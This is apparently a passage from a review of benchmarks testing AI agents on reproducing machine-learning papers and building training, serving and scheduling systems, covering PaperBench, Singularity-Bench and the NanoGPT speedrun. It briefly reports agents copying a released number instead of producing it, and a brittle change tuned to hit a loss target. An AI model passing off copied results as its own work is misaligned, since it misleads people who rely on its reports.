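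A single pass-or-fail grade would be uninformative for a task this large, so Starace and colleagues worked with the original authors to break the 20 replications into 8,316 small requirements. Each requirement covers whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. A language model grades each one, and the score is a weighted average of the grades. Unlike AutoExperiment's pass rate, this score doesn't drop sharply when one component fails, because the agent keeps the credit for the rest.

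In 2025 the best agent in the main test, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The o1 agent was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The agents' final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. These agents could write a lot of plausible code quickly but were poor at turning it into finished experiments.

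Current scores are far higher, but most of the published ones come from PaperBench Code-Dev, an easier test in which the grader reads the code and nothing is run. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported Code-Dev scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The comparable score from 2025 is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, not the 21.0% on the full test. The graders and scaffolds differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

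A high Code-Dev score doesn't establish that the experiments work. For o1, Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between Code-Dev scores and scores on the full benchmark, and they describe Code-Dev as a noisy indication of full performance. Results on the full benchmark are scarcer, partly because of the cost. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) estimates that grading alone costs about $832 for one attempt at all 20 papers. The research system it introduces, using Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, scored between 18% and 32% on two of those papers. Those aren't the strongest models of 2026, so the gap between these scores and Qwen's reflects the models as well as the test.

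*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer benchmark from another group, UniPat AI, suggests that the gap between writing code and getting results persists. It covers 93 papers, mostly from fields such as photonics, chemistry and materials science. The grader reruns each submission from a clean start and counts only the evidence from that run. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but no agent scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on more than 14% of tasks. The typical task has 38 criteria, so an agent can meet most of them and still miss that threshold. Agents also had to use specialised simulation software, which makes the benchmark a poor measure of machine-learning research.

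### Varying the code with 2026 models

AutoExperiment appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the pass rates above are for older models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models. Two other 2026 studies vary the supplied code in different ways, but each lacks something AutoExperiment has.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts 100 machine-learning papers by what their authors released. The agent has to reproduce one central result from each paper, within a tolerance set in advance. The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, and of the best agent in each group.

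| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code (data public) | 33 | 12% | 15% |

The pattern resembles AutoExperiment's, but each row contains different papers. Authors who release no code may also describe their methods less fully or work on problems that are harder to reproduce, so part of the difference between the rows could come from the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the scores probably understate what leading agents can do.

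The records of individual runs show that 58 of the 73 successful runs used the paper's own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs. When there was no code, the most common mistake, made in 38 of 132 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance.

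The released code also caused some failures. In nine runs, the agent copied a number that came with the release instead of producing one. In 18 of the 136 runs with everything supplied, it measured the wrong released file. Even the best agent failed on most of these papers, although agents have solved nearly all of CORE-Bench's tasks. Two likely reasons are that the agents here used weaker models and that they had to build the software environment for recent papers and choose the right experiment themselves.

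Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, kept the paper the same and used stronger models, but tested only one paper. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce 72 published estimates from a study of immigration and support for social policy. The five conditions ranged from the research question and data alone to full access to the original materials.

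Both agents matched every estimate exactly when they had the original code. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% on average. Codex matched 1.1% when given only the methods description and 39.4% when it also had the model specification and results. In the latter case, two of the five runs matched at least 95.8% of the estimates, while others matched almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs had recovered the original statistical routine and rounding rules.

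An exact match is a strict standard, though. When an estimate only had to have the right sign and statistical significance, Claude Code got 68.6% right from the methods description and Codex got 77.8%. With the model specification, both exceeded 91%. A 5% tolerance like AutoExperiment's would fall between these two standards.

Most of the remaining errors that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected came from gaps in the paper. For example, neither the article nor its supplement explained how the researchers handled a code for missing income data, which was clear only from their program. Several choices were defensible, and an agent had no way to know which one the researchers made. In principle the methods section should be enough, and Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) examine whether it is for social science more broadly.

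Supplied code saves the agent work and contains details that the paper omits. AutoExperiment removes both benefits when it blanks out a function, so a failed attempt might reflect poor programming, which a better model would fix, or a missing detail that no reader could have recovered. A repeat on current models could separate these causes by adding a condition in which the agent also gets the authors' clarifications, as it does in PaperBench.

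## Singularity-Bench: building AI systems from a minimal codebase

AutoExperiment removes parts of finished research code, and agents' scores fall steeply as more is removed. In Singularity-Bench (November 2026), Zhou and colleagues instead gave agents small codebases and asked them to build whole systems, such as a trained language model or the software that serves one to users. They compared the results with systems that companies and research groups use. Agents that can only improve working code should do badly on this benchmark, so it is the strongest test so far of the view that agents are better at improving code than at building systems.

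### The six tasks

In each task, the agent has a fixed number of hours on NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, without internet access, to improve one metric. A human-built system does the same job on the same hardware.

| Task | Starter code and materials | Time and GPUs | What the agent must build | Human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | nanoGPT and 8 million web documents | 12 h, 4 GPUs | A language model that predicts unseen web text | OLMo 2 recipe, run in Megatron-LM |
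| Mid-training | Megatron-LM and 15 public datasets | 12 h, 4 GPUs | A version of Llama 3.2 1B that does well after a fixed round of reinforcement learning | PRISM data mixture, run in Megatron-LM |
| Post-training | A minimal reinforcement-learning framework, 655 tasks and a program that runs them | 12 h, 4 GPUs | A training system that makes GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent | Miles, with its published recipe |
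| Serving | PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers and a naive server | 12 h, 4 GPUs | An engine that runs GLM-5.3-Flash for many users | SGLang, with its published recipe |
| Scaffold | A bare starter scaffold, Python's standard library and access to models | 6 h, 1 GPU | A scaffold for coding agents | Claude Code |
| Cluster management | A naive policy and an interface to the vLLM engine | 4 h, 16 GPUs | A scheduler that shares the GPUs among 28 models | NVIDIA's Dynamo with the KAI Scheduler |

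The tasks follow the order of building an AI agent. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and mid-training continues this training on more carefully chosen data. Post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. The other three tasks concern the software that runs a finished model.

The "minimal" codebases provide very different amounts of code. nanoGPT can already train a model, so an agent could treat the pre-training task as incremental optimization. In mid-training, the agent gets the same training system that produced the human result and competes mostly on its choice of data. In the cluster task, the agent decides where each model runs, but vLLM does the serving. The post-training, serving and scaffold tasks come closest to starting from scratch, though in serving the agent can check its implementation of the model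 against a slow one in Transformers.

### The Singularity-Index and the results

The Singularity-Index averages the agent's results relative to the human-built systems:

Index = 1/6 × (human perplexity / agent perplexity + the sum of agent score / human score over the other five tasks)

Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss, so lower is better and its ratio is inverted. A failed task counts as 0, and the ratios can exceed 1.

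Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scores 1.25. The other ten agents, which pair six other models with either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, average 0.60. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks second.

| Task and measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built system | Opus 5.5's ratio | GPT-6.1 Sol | Agents ahead of the human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 | 13.33 | 4 of 11 |
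| Mid-training, accuracy | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 3 of 11 |
| Post-training, share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 | 0.530 | 0 of 11 |
| Serving, income per GPU-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 | 1.41 | $9.70 | 2 of 11 |
| Scaffold, average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 | 0.309 | 1 of 11 |
| Cluster management, service score | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 | 0.392 | 2 of 11 |
| Singularity-Index | 1.25 | 1.00 | | 0.97 | |

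Opus 5.5 is ahead on five tasks. On post-training, it and the Miles-trained model each solve 18 problems that the other misses, so Zhou and colleagues count the result as a match. More than half of Opus 5.5's lead on the index comes from mid-training. It averages 1.14 over the other five tasks.

Unlike the gap-closed scores of RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench, the index has no lower reference point, which makes weak agents look better. Before any post-training, GLM-4.7-Flash already solves 38.4% of the coding tasks, which would score 0.71 on the index. One agent raised that to 39.9%, a gain within the noise, and scored 0.74. An index of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean an agent got 60% of the way to the human-built systems. On the gap-closed measure, Opus 5.5 would score 0.96 for post-training, with the untrained model at 0, and 2.8 for mid-training, with reinforcement learning alone at 0.

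### Training a language model from nanoGPT

The pre-training agent may change anything except the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the model predicts. The agent's main decision is how to use 12 hours of computing. A larger model can learn more from each token, but it processes fewer tokens in that time.

Opus 5.5 measured the hardware's training speed before choosing the model's size. Its main run, under way after 44 minutes, trained a model with 0.68 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) on 21.6 billion tokens. The human-built system had 1.07 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. It used about twice as much computation but ended with a worse perplexity.

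Zhou and colleagues name several plausible reasons. Opus 5.5 used Muon instead of AdamW as its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network. It made 1.4 times as many updates, each using half as much text. It also reduced the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of training, whereas the OLMo 2 recipe made its final drop to zero over the last 1.3%. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

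The agent therefore won through its training choices, while Megatron-LM remained the faster system. Megatron-LM trained in FP8, a compact number format that speeds up arithmetic, and no agent did. A researcher could change the optimizer, model size and learning-rate schedule in an existing script, so the result is good evidence that the agent can design a training run but weak evidence that it can build a training system.

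Some systems work did affect the results. The supplied compiler software didn't support the GB300, so agents had to patch it to get fast code. The five runs that patched it reached 795 to 923 trillion operations per second per GPU, while the five that didn't patch it reached 307 to 513. These speed differences largely separated good results from bad ones, since the five best models were also the five that received the most computation.

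### Building a serving engine

A serving engine takes requests from many users and runs a model to answer them. The agent has to run GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters with 17 billion active at a time, on four GPUs. The container has no production engine and lacks two libraries of fast attention kernels, FlashAttention-4 and FlashInfer.

To score an engine, Zhou and colleagues replay 16 recorded coding sessions at once for 15 minutes. The recordings come from the open-source benchmark that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra announced in *AgentX* (2026). A coding agent resends its growing conversation at every turn, so prompts are long, with a median of 89,000 tokens, and each largely repeats the one before. The engine earns $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens on completed requests. Its score counts only if it returns responses of the right length and keeps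 95% of the reference accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The agent building the engine doesn't know which problems are in the set.

Opus 5.5's engine earned $11.52 per GPU-hour and SGLang earned $8.18. Both earned about 1.2 cents per completed request, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of requests completed, 983 for Opus 5.5's engine and 705 for SGLang. Both produced about 125 tokens per second in a typical response, but users waited less for Opus 5.5's engine to start responding. Nine in ten of its requests got their first token within 0.48 seconds, compared with 12.0 seconds for SGLang.

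Several parts of the design contributed:

- **Prefix caching.** The engine stores the model's internal state after it reads a prompt and reuses that state when the same text comes back. Some of GLM-5.3-Flash's layers keep a running summary of the text, so the engine has to save snapshots at exactly the right positions.
- **Scheduling.** Requests with little new text to read go first, so a short follow-up doesn't wait behind a long new prompt. SGLang read prompts in order of arrival.
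- **Speculative decoding.** A small extra layer guesses one token ahead and the main model checks the guess. In the agent's own tests, income rose from $8.42 to $9.72 with this change.
- **Faster kernels.** Combining steps that had run separately raised income from $7.23 to $8.08 at an earlier stage.

GPT-6.1 Sol's engine also beat SGLang, although users waited longer for their first token. It ordered requests by how much new text it had to read per dollar earned, and gave priority to any that had waited more than 30 seconds. This reduced the number of very slow requests.

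The results drop sharply after these two. Opus 5's engine earned $1.47, and six of the 11 engines scored zero. Two engines ran out of memory. Another answered only 74.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, below the required 88.2%. One kept working through requests that users had already abandoned, so all 560 mathematics requests waiting behind them timed out. Most of these engines could produce text but failed under load. In late 2026, most of the agents tested were still seriously weak at building large systems.

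The main results also rest on one run per agent and task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task with Opus 5.5 at four lower settings for reasoning effort, and it beat SGLang at two of them. GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang only at its highest setting and earned between $1.55 and $6.29 at the others. Opus 5.5 therefore beat SGLang in three of five runs, and the ranking of the runs didn't follow the amount of effort. Several runs stopped long before their 12 hours were up.

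In another rerun, Zhou and colleagues required agents to delegate at least five pieces of work to helper agents. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced the starter server with its own engine within an hour. With helpers, it kept the starter server's basic design and patched it, after one helper warned that a rewrite was "not a safe flag change". Its income fell from $9.70 to $2.09. The agent also ran 8 full tests instead of 21, so the design probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Opus 5.5 gave its helpers GPUs to test on, and its income at the high-effort setting rose from $7.31 to $10.32. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol did much better in the run where it built a new system than in the one where it improved the system it had.

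### How Opus 5.5 did on the other four tasks

In mid-training, Opus 5.5 trained the model almost entirely on worked solutions with checked answers, written in the format that the later reinforcement-learning stage uses. It also made sure the model learned to finish its reasoning within the length limit. PRISM spent 52.5% of its tokens on ordinary web text and code. Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning stage mostly teaches the answer format, so a model that already knows the format has a large advantage. Opus 5.5 had to work this out because the final exams were hidden. Its score was 1.82 times PRISM's, but that doesn't mean its data would make a better model for general use. Three agents produced models that scored about half as well as the base model would have without any mid-training.

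The post-training agent has to connect a model that attempts coding tasks to a program that updates the model from the results. Opus 5.5 used three GPUs for the attempts and one for the updates. It trained only 1.5 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters, which let it send each new version to the other GPUs in less than a second. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5 all matched Miles. None of the eight agents built on open-weight models made a clear improvement, and small errors often ruined their runs. One saved its model without most of the trained weights, and others made updates so small that rounding erased them.

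The win on the scaffold task is the narrowest. Each scaffold runs five programming tasks with three different models, for 15 results. Opus 5.5's scaffold fixed one more bug than Claude Code, which accounted for 0.067 of its score of 0.468. Without that fix, it would have scored 0.401 and lost to Claude Code. On the GPU kernel tasks, Claude Code scored higher, 0.507 to 0.447.

The cluster management score combines the share of requests answered on time with the share completed for each model. Opus 5.5 measured how much models slow each other down when they share a GPU, found slowdowns of up to tenfold, and scheduled them to take turns. This change, along with reserved capacity and tighter limits on simultaneous requests, raised its score by 0.04 in its own tests. Its lead over NVIDIA's system shrank to almost nothing at the highest load, where it scored 0.475 and NVIDIA's system scored 0.469.

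### Adapted recipes and tuned references

The phrase "human baseline" could mean either a tuned reference or an adapted recipe. People produce a tuned reference by pursuing the same objective on the same hardware as the agent, measuring their results and trying again. An adapted recipe is a method that people developed for a broader or different purpose and the benchmark's designers then fitted to the task. An agent that beats an adapted recipe has done better than the sensible off-the-shelf choice, but only comparison with a tuned reference shows whether it has done better than skilled people given the same task.

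All six of Singularity-Bench's references resemble adapted recipes. For pre-training, Zhou and colleagues ran two published OLMo configurations under the 12-hour limit and kept the better one, a much smaller search than the agents could do. They moved the Miles recipe from eight older GPUs to four GB300s, changed the scaffold and switched off part of the training objective that agents weren't allowed to use. SGLang ran with the published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash, whereas Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours measuring its engine on sample traffic and adjusting it to earn more. Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models, but here it had to run models from three other companies.

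The results suggest that people could have improved these references with modest effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat NVIDIA's cluster software with 21 cents' worth of model calls. The pre-training reference lost despite using twice the computation, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to the 12-hour budget. By contrast, no agent beat the Miles recipe, which was written for the same model and a very similar kind of training. But SGLang's recipe also matched the model and lost by a wide margin, so a close match doesn't guarantee a strong reference.

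Agents look less impressive against a reference that people have tuned for the same objective. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares agents with the human record in a public contest to train a small model efficiently. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to that record. Opus 5 closed only 53.6%, although on Singularity-Bench it comfortably beat the respected OLMo 2 recipe, with a perplexity of 12.89 against 14.17. The two tasks differ in more than their references, so the references may not fully explain this contrast.

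The results do support Zhou and colleagues' narrower claim about each task, that an agent that matches the reference could substitute for the human-built system at that layer. A company that needed an engine for this traffic would have earned more with Opus 5.5's engine than with SGLang at its published settings. It is still unknown whether the company would have earned more than if a good engineer had spent 12 hours working on SGLang.

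### What the agents already knew

Blocking internet access stops an agent from downloading SGLang, but models learn from public code, and the reference systems for most of these tasks are open source. SGLang uses prefix caching and speculative decoding, so an agent that builds an engine with both may be recalling a known design more than inventing one.

Building an engine from familiar ideas still takes skill. Human engineers also know the existing systems, and we still credit them with building their engines. Knowing the designs wasn't enough, since six engines failed completely, and Opus 5.5 also had to fit the designs to an unusual model and new hardware. The results apply best to systems with well-documented predecessors and are weaker evidence of what agents would do without one.

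Singularity-Bench also can't settle whether agents are better at improving systems than building them, because it has no task in which the same agent starts with SGLang's source code and tries to make it faster. Results from other tests can't replace that comparison. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) reports on a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to modify working programs. Opus 5.5 won on 86% of the tasks there and on five of six in Singularity-Bench, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the problems and the experts' programs are different. Singularity-Bench does show that at least one agent can build a large system, which rules out the strong view that agents can improve working code but can't build large systems.

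### 1GC-7RC: new models, supplied training code

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa et al., May 2026) also seems at first to test whether agents can build AI systems. In six of its seven tasks, agents must train a model from random starting weights. The seventh, labelling the objects in photographs pixel by pixel, comes with two pretrained networks because training one within the time limit isn't feasible.

However, every task gives the agent starter code in the same layout as the Shakespeare task, with a locked `prepare.py` and a `train.py` that already contains a full model and training loop. The table lists the supplied models and the best average result among seven agents. Each agent's average covers only the valid runs out of its five.

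| Task | Supplied model | Supplied script's score | Best agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare text, bits per byte (lower is better) | Four-layer GPT | 3.438 | 2.086 |
| Image classification, accuracy | Small residual network | 0.343 | 0.690 |
| Image segmentation, overlap with the correct labels | Pretrained network with a simple decoder | 0.660 | 0.832 |
| Molecule classification, AUROC (a ranking measure) | Five-layer graph network | 0.706 | 0.778 |
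| Forest type from map data, accuracy | Three-layer network | 0.806 | 0.972 |
| Electricity-transformer forecasts, squared error (lower is better) | DLinear, a simple linear model | 0.384 | 0.376 |
| News classification, accuracy | Character-level network | 0.793 | 0.932 |

The overall score is the average percentage improvement over the supplied script. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest at 30.2%, and Qwen 3.6 Plus the lowest at 18.8%. Almost half of Opus 4.7's total comes from image classification, where it doubled the baseline's score. That baseline, like most of the others, had trained for only five passes over the data, so part of the gain may come from using more of the time allowed. The forecasting baseline was already strong, and three of the seven agents did worse than it on average.

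Many of the best results came from small changes to a familiar design. In the best forecasting run, the agent kept the supplied DLinear model, changed how it measured errors during training and used more of the data for training. Three agents switched to newer network components on the Shakespeare task, and they had the three lowest overall scores in the benchmark. The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI kept the older components and tuned them. GPT-5.5 often trained several models and combined their predictions. This approach won four of the seven tasks when Kampa and colleagues counted each agent's best run.

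In *1GC-7RC*, 6 of 245 runs (about 2%) failed to produce a valid score, compared with 8 of the 66 submissions (about 12%) to Singularity-Bench. The Singularity-Bench agents were mostly newer, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. The smaller problems in *1GC-7RC* must explain some of it, but the supplied code for loading data, training and scoring also leaves an agent with far fewer ways to fail. *1GC-7RC* is therefore mainly evidence that agents can improve a training script, even though the models they train are new.

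## The NanoGPT speedrun: improving one training script

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all improve the same training script, and each record-breaking version becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Researchers can use these versions to vary the quality of the code that agents start from, whereas AutoExperiment varied the amount. The code ranges from a plain script with much room for improvement to one that dozens of people have tuned for two years.

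### The contest and its records

In *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's organiser, Jordan (2024), requires the script to train a model until its validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is 3.28 or lower, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. The target comes from a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy's script took 45 minutes and counts as record 1.

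Contestants may change the network, the optimizer and almost everything else, but not the stream of training or validation text. The final loss varies a little from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target at p < 0.01.

| Record | Date | Training time | Time saved | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 min | | Karpathy's script |
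| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 min | 13.6 min | Tuned learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | 6.5 min | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 10 | November 2024 | 7.8 min | 24 s | A more compact number format, bfloat16 |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | 2.2 min | FlexAttention, a library for fast attention |
| 18 | January 2025 | 3.4 min | 10 s | One constant lowered from 30 to 15 |
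| 21 | January 2025 | 2.93 min | 3.5 s | Smaller batches |

Record 21 was still the latest in May 2025. By March 2026 there were 77 records and the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over Karpathy's script. In April METR (2026) sorted those records by the origin of their ideas, with help from Claude Code. Techniques that contestants imported from papers and libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold. These three figures multiply to roughly the total speedup. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions.

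The quality of the starting script therefore affects both how much it can be improved and what kind of work that takes. Known techniques can take someone a long way from record 2, but most of them are already in the script by record 60. Later improvements were also small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind that drop, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Ten were machine-learning changes that saved roughly 19 seconds in total, and six were engineering changes that saved about nine.

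### Agents in the record list

Four of the 77 entries in the record credit an AI system alongside a person, the earliest from late 2025. One sped up the way the GPUs share work, two improved low-level kernels, and one changed the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. Station, the system credited in the last of these, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

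METR rates all four changes as fairly shallow, but says they look much like a random sample of recent human entries. The list doesn't show how many attempts failed before each success, how much compute the systems used or how closely people directed them, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated research system lowered the best time further in June 2026, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. That is 35 times as fast as Karpathy's script, but the system itself reduced the time by less than 3%.

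### The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark

Zhao and colleagues turned the first 21 records into a benchmark, with one task for each step from one record to the next. They left out record 7, which came only from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the script uses, leaving 19 tasks.

The agent either has to find its own improvement without hints, or it gets a description of what the next record changed and has to reproduce that improvement. The description can be pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a paragraph of text, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these.

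The score is the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

FSR = (starting record's time − agent's time) / (starting record's time − next record's time)

This is the gap-closed formula, with a different baseline and reference for each task. The table shows the calculation for two tasks, the introduction of Muon and the switch to bfloat16.

| | Muon | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 31.4 min | 8.2 min |
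| Next record | 24.9 min | 7.8 min |
| Agent's time | 28.0 min | 8.0 min |
| FSR | 3.4 / 6.5 = 0.52 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |
| Speedup over the starting record | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Change in FSR from a timing error of 0.1 min | 0.015 | 0.25 |

The agent's scores on the two tasks are almost the same, but it cut training time by 11% in one and by 2% in the other. The scores also differ in reliability, because a six-second timing error barely changes the score when the gap is six and a half minutes but moves it by a quarter of the scale when the gap is 24 seconds.

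Errors of that size are plausible. METR (2026), which later tested agents on the speedrun, describes a contestant who re-ran an 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds, a difference of 0.7%. The same percentage error in the agent's time would change the FSR by 0.03 in the Muon task and 0.15 in the bfloat16 task. Contestants avoid this problem by timing the old and new scripts on the same machine and subtracting only the difference from the official record. Zhao and colleagues similarly re-ran all the human records on the agents' hardware, which removes most of the consistent differences between machines but not the random variation between runs.

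The gaps between records had narrowed by the last step in the benchmark, where an agent has to reproduce record 21's saving of 3.5 seconds. Soon after that record, Jordan banned a compiler setting and changed how the clock treats the warm-up steps. Under the new rules, the same script took 3.8 seconds longer, which is more than the agent has to save.

### Results with the models of 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods, six hint settings and three repeats, for a total of 6,840 runs. In each run, the agent could try up to 20 scripts, each limited to an hour. The simplest method, flat search, makes every attempt a separate edit of the starting script. The others build on earlier attempts, and some also try to repair scripts that crashed. The table gives average FSR for the most elaborate method, multi-AIDE, which pursues several lines of work at once and tries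 to repair crashed scripts.

| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 0.20 of the speedup on average. The best result with every hint was 0.46. Even an agent that had been told what to change recovered less than half of the speedup, so a lack of ideas can't explain those failures. Pseudocode also helped o3-mini much more than a description in words did, which suggests that these models struggled to turn a known idea into correct code inside an existing script.

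Search made less difference than the hints. With pseudocode, o3-mini scored between 0.40 and 0.43 under all five methods, including flat search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages are misleading because a few runs did well while many crashed. The average of the middle half of its results was close to zero.

More information sometimes hurt performance. Adding the text description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score under every search method. On record 12, which depends on FlexAttention, giving the model a guide to that library cut its score from 0.10 to 0.06.

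Agents generally scored lower as the starting record got stronger. The narrower gaps between later records make individual scores noisier, but random noise alone wouldn't lower the average, so the later tasks were probably harder. The later scripts already contain more interacting parts, and some records bundle several changes, such as Record 20, which combines five changes from six contributors. The models may also have been less familiar with the ideas.

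In another experiment, o3-mini had to continue from the script it had written for the previous task instead of starting from the human record, with the same model, search method and hints. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human script, it recovered about 60% of that speedup. Part of the drop may occur because a slower starting script leaves more time to make up. Still, the benchmark normally replaces the agent's work with a good human script before every task, which hides how quickly an agent's own shortcomings can accumulate.

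### What newer agents have done

Rerunning that study's 19 tasks with current models would give misleading results, because all 21 records date from before February 2025 and newer models have learned about many of them in training. METR saw this when it started agents from record 12. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, the main change in record 14. A high FSR could therefore reflect memory of the next record.

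In its main test, METR started six agents from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. None of the models showed any knowledge of later records. Each agent had 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, including compute. The two strongest were Claude Opus 4.8, which made the script about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the scripts.

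METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, worth about 0.4%, and Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, worth 0.6% to 0.8%. He rejected others as brittle, such as GPT-5.5's change to stop updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and estimated that acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

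A gain of 1.5% is more significant than it sounds, because people also find this script hard to improve. METR estimates that each recent 1% took around 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates for the other records. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would match the agent's gain, and estimates this at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. If 1% costs $1,000 of human work instead, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether to hire a person.

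Prime Intellect has tested agents on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedule and related settings. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) described 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned script that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps.

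Both tests included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3%, compared with its 1.5% gain in METR's test. The weaker starting script probably explains much of the difference, although the two tracks measure different things. GPT-5.5 cut the steps by only 1.7%, not much more than its 1% gain in METR's test, though its best run lasted little more than a day.

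The stronger agents were better at running experiments. According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single unlucky run or after their own bug made it fail. The best agents repeated borderline experiments, kept small gains and later tested whether each part of the script still helped. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day, or eight percentage points of the gap, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

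None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), tested more directly whether agents could invent one. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 could read other contestants' submissions, and after about 10,000 training runs Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Its winning script combined several methods that people had recently published. In a separate session, the agents could try only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they failed to improve the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, so the record wasn't fully autonomous.

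### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a smaller version of the same kind of task that anyone can run (Karpathy, 2026). It uses the same split between a locked `prepare.py` and an editable `train.py` as *1GC-7RC*. In *autoresearch*, `train.py` contains a complete GPT-style model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The human user writes the agent's instructions in a third file, `program.md`.

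The agent edits the script, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the validation loss (in bits per byte) improves. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 overnight.

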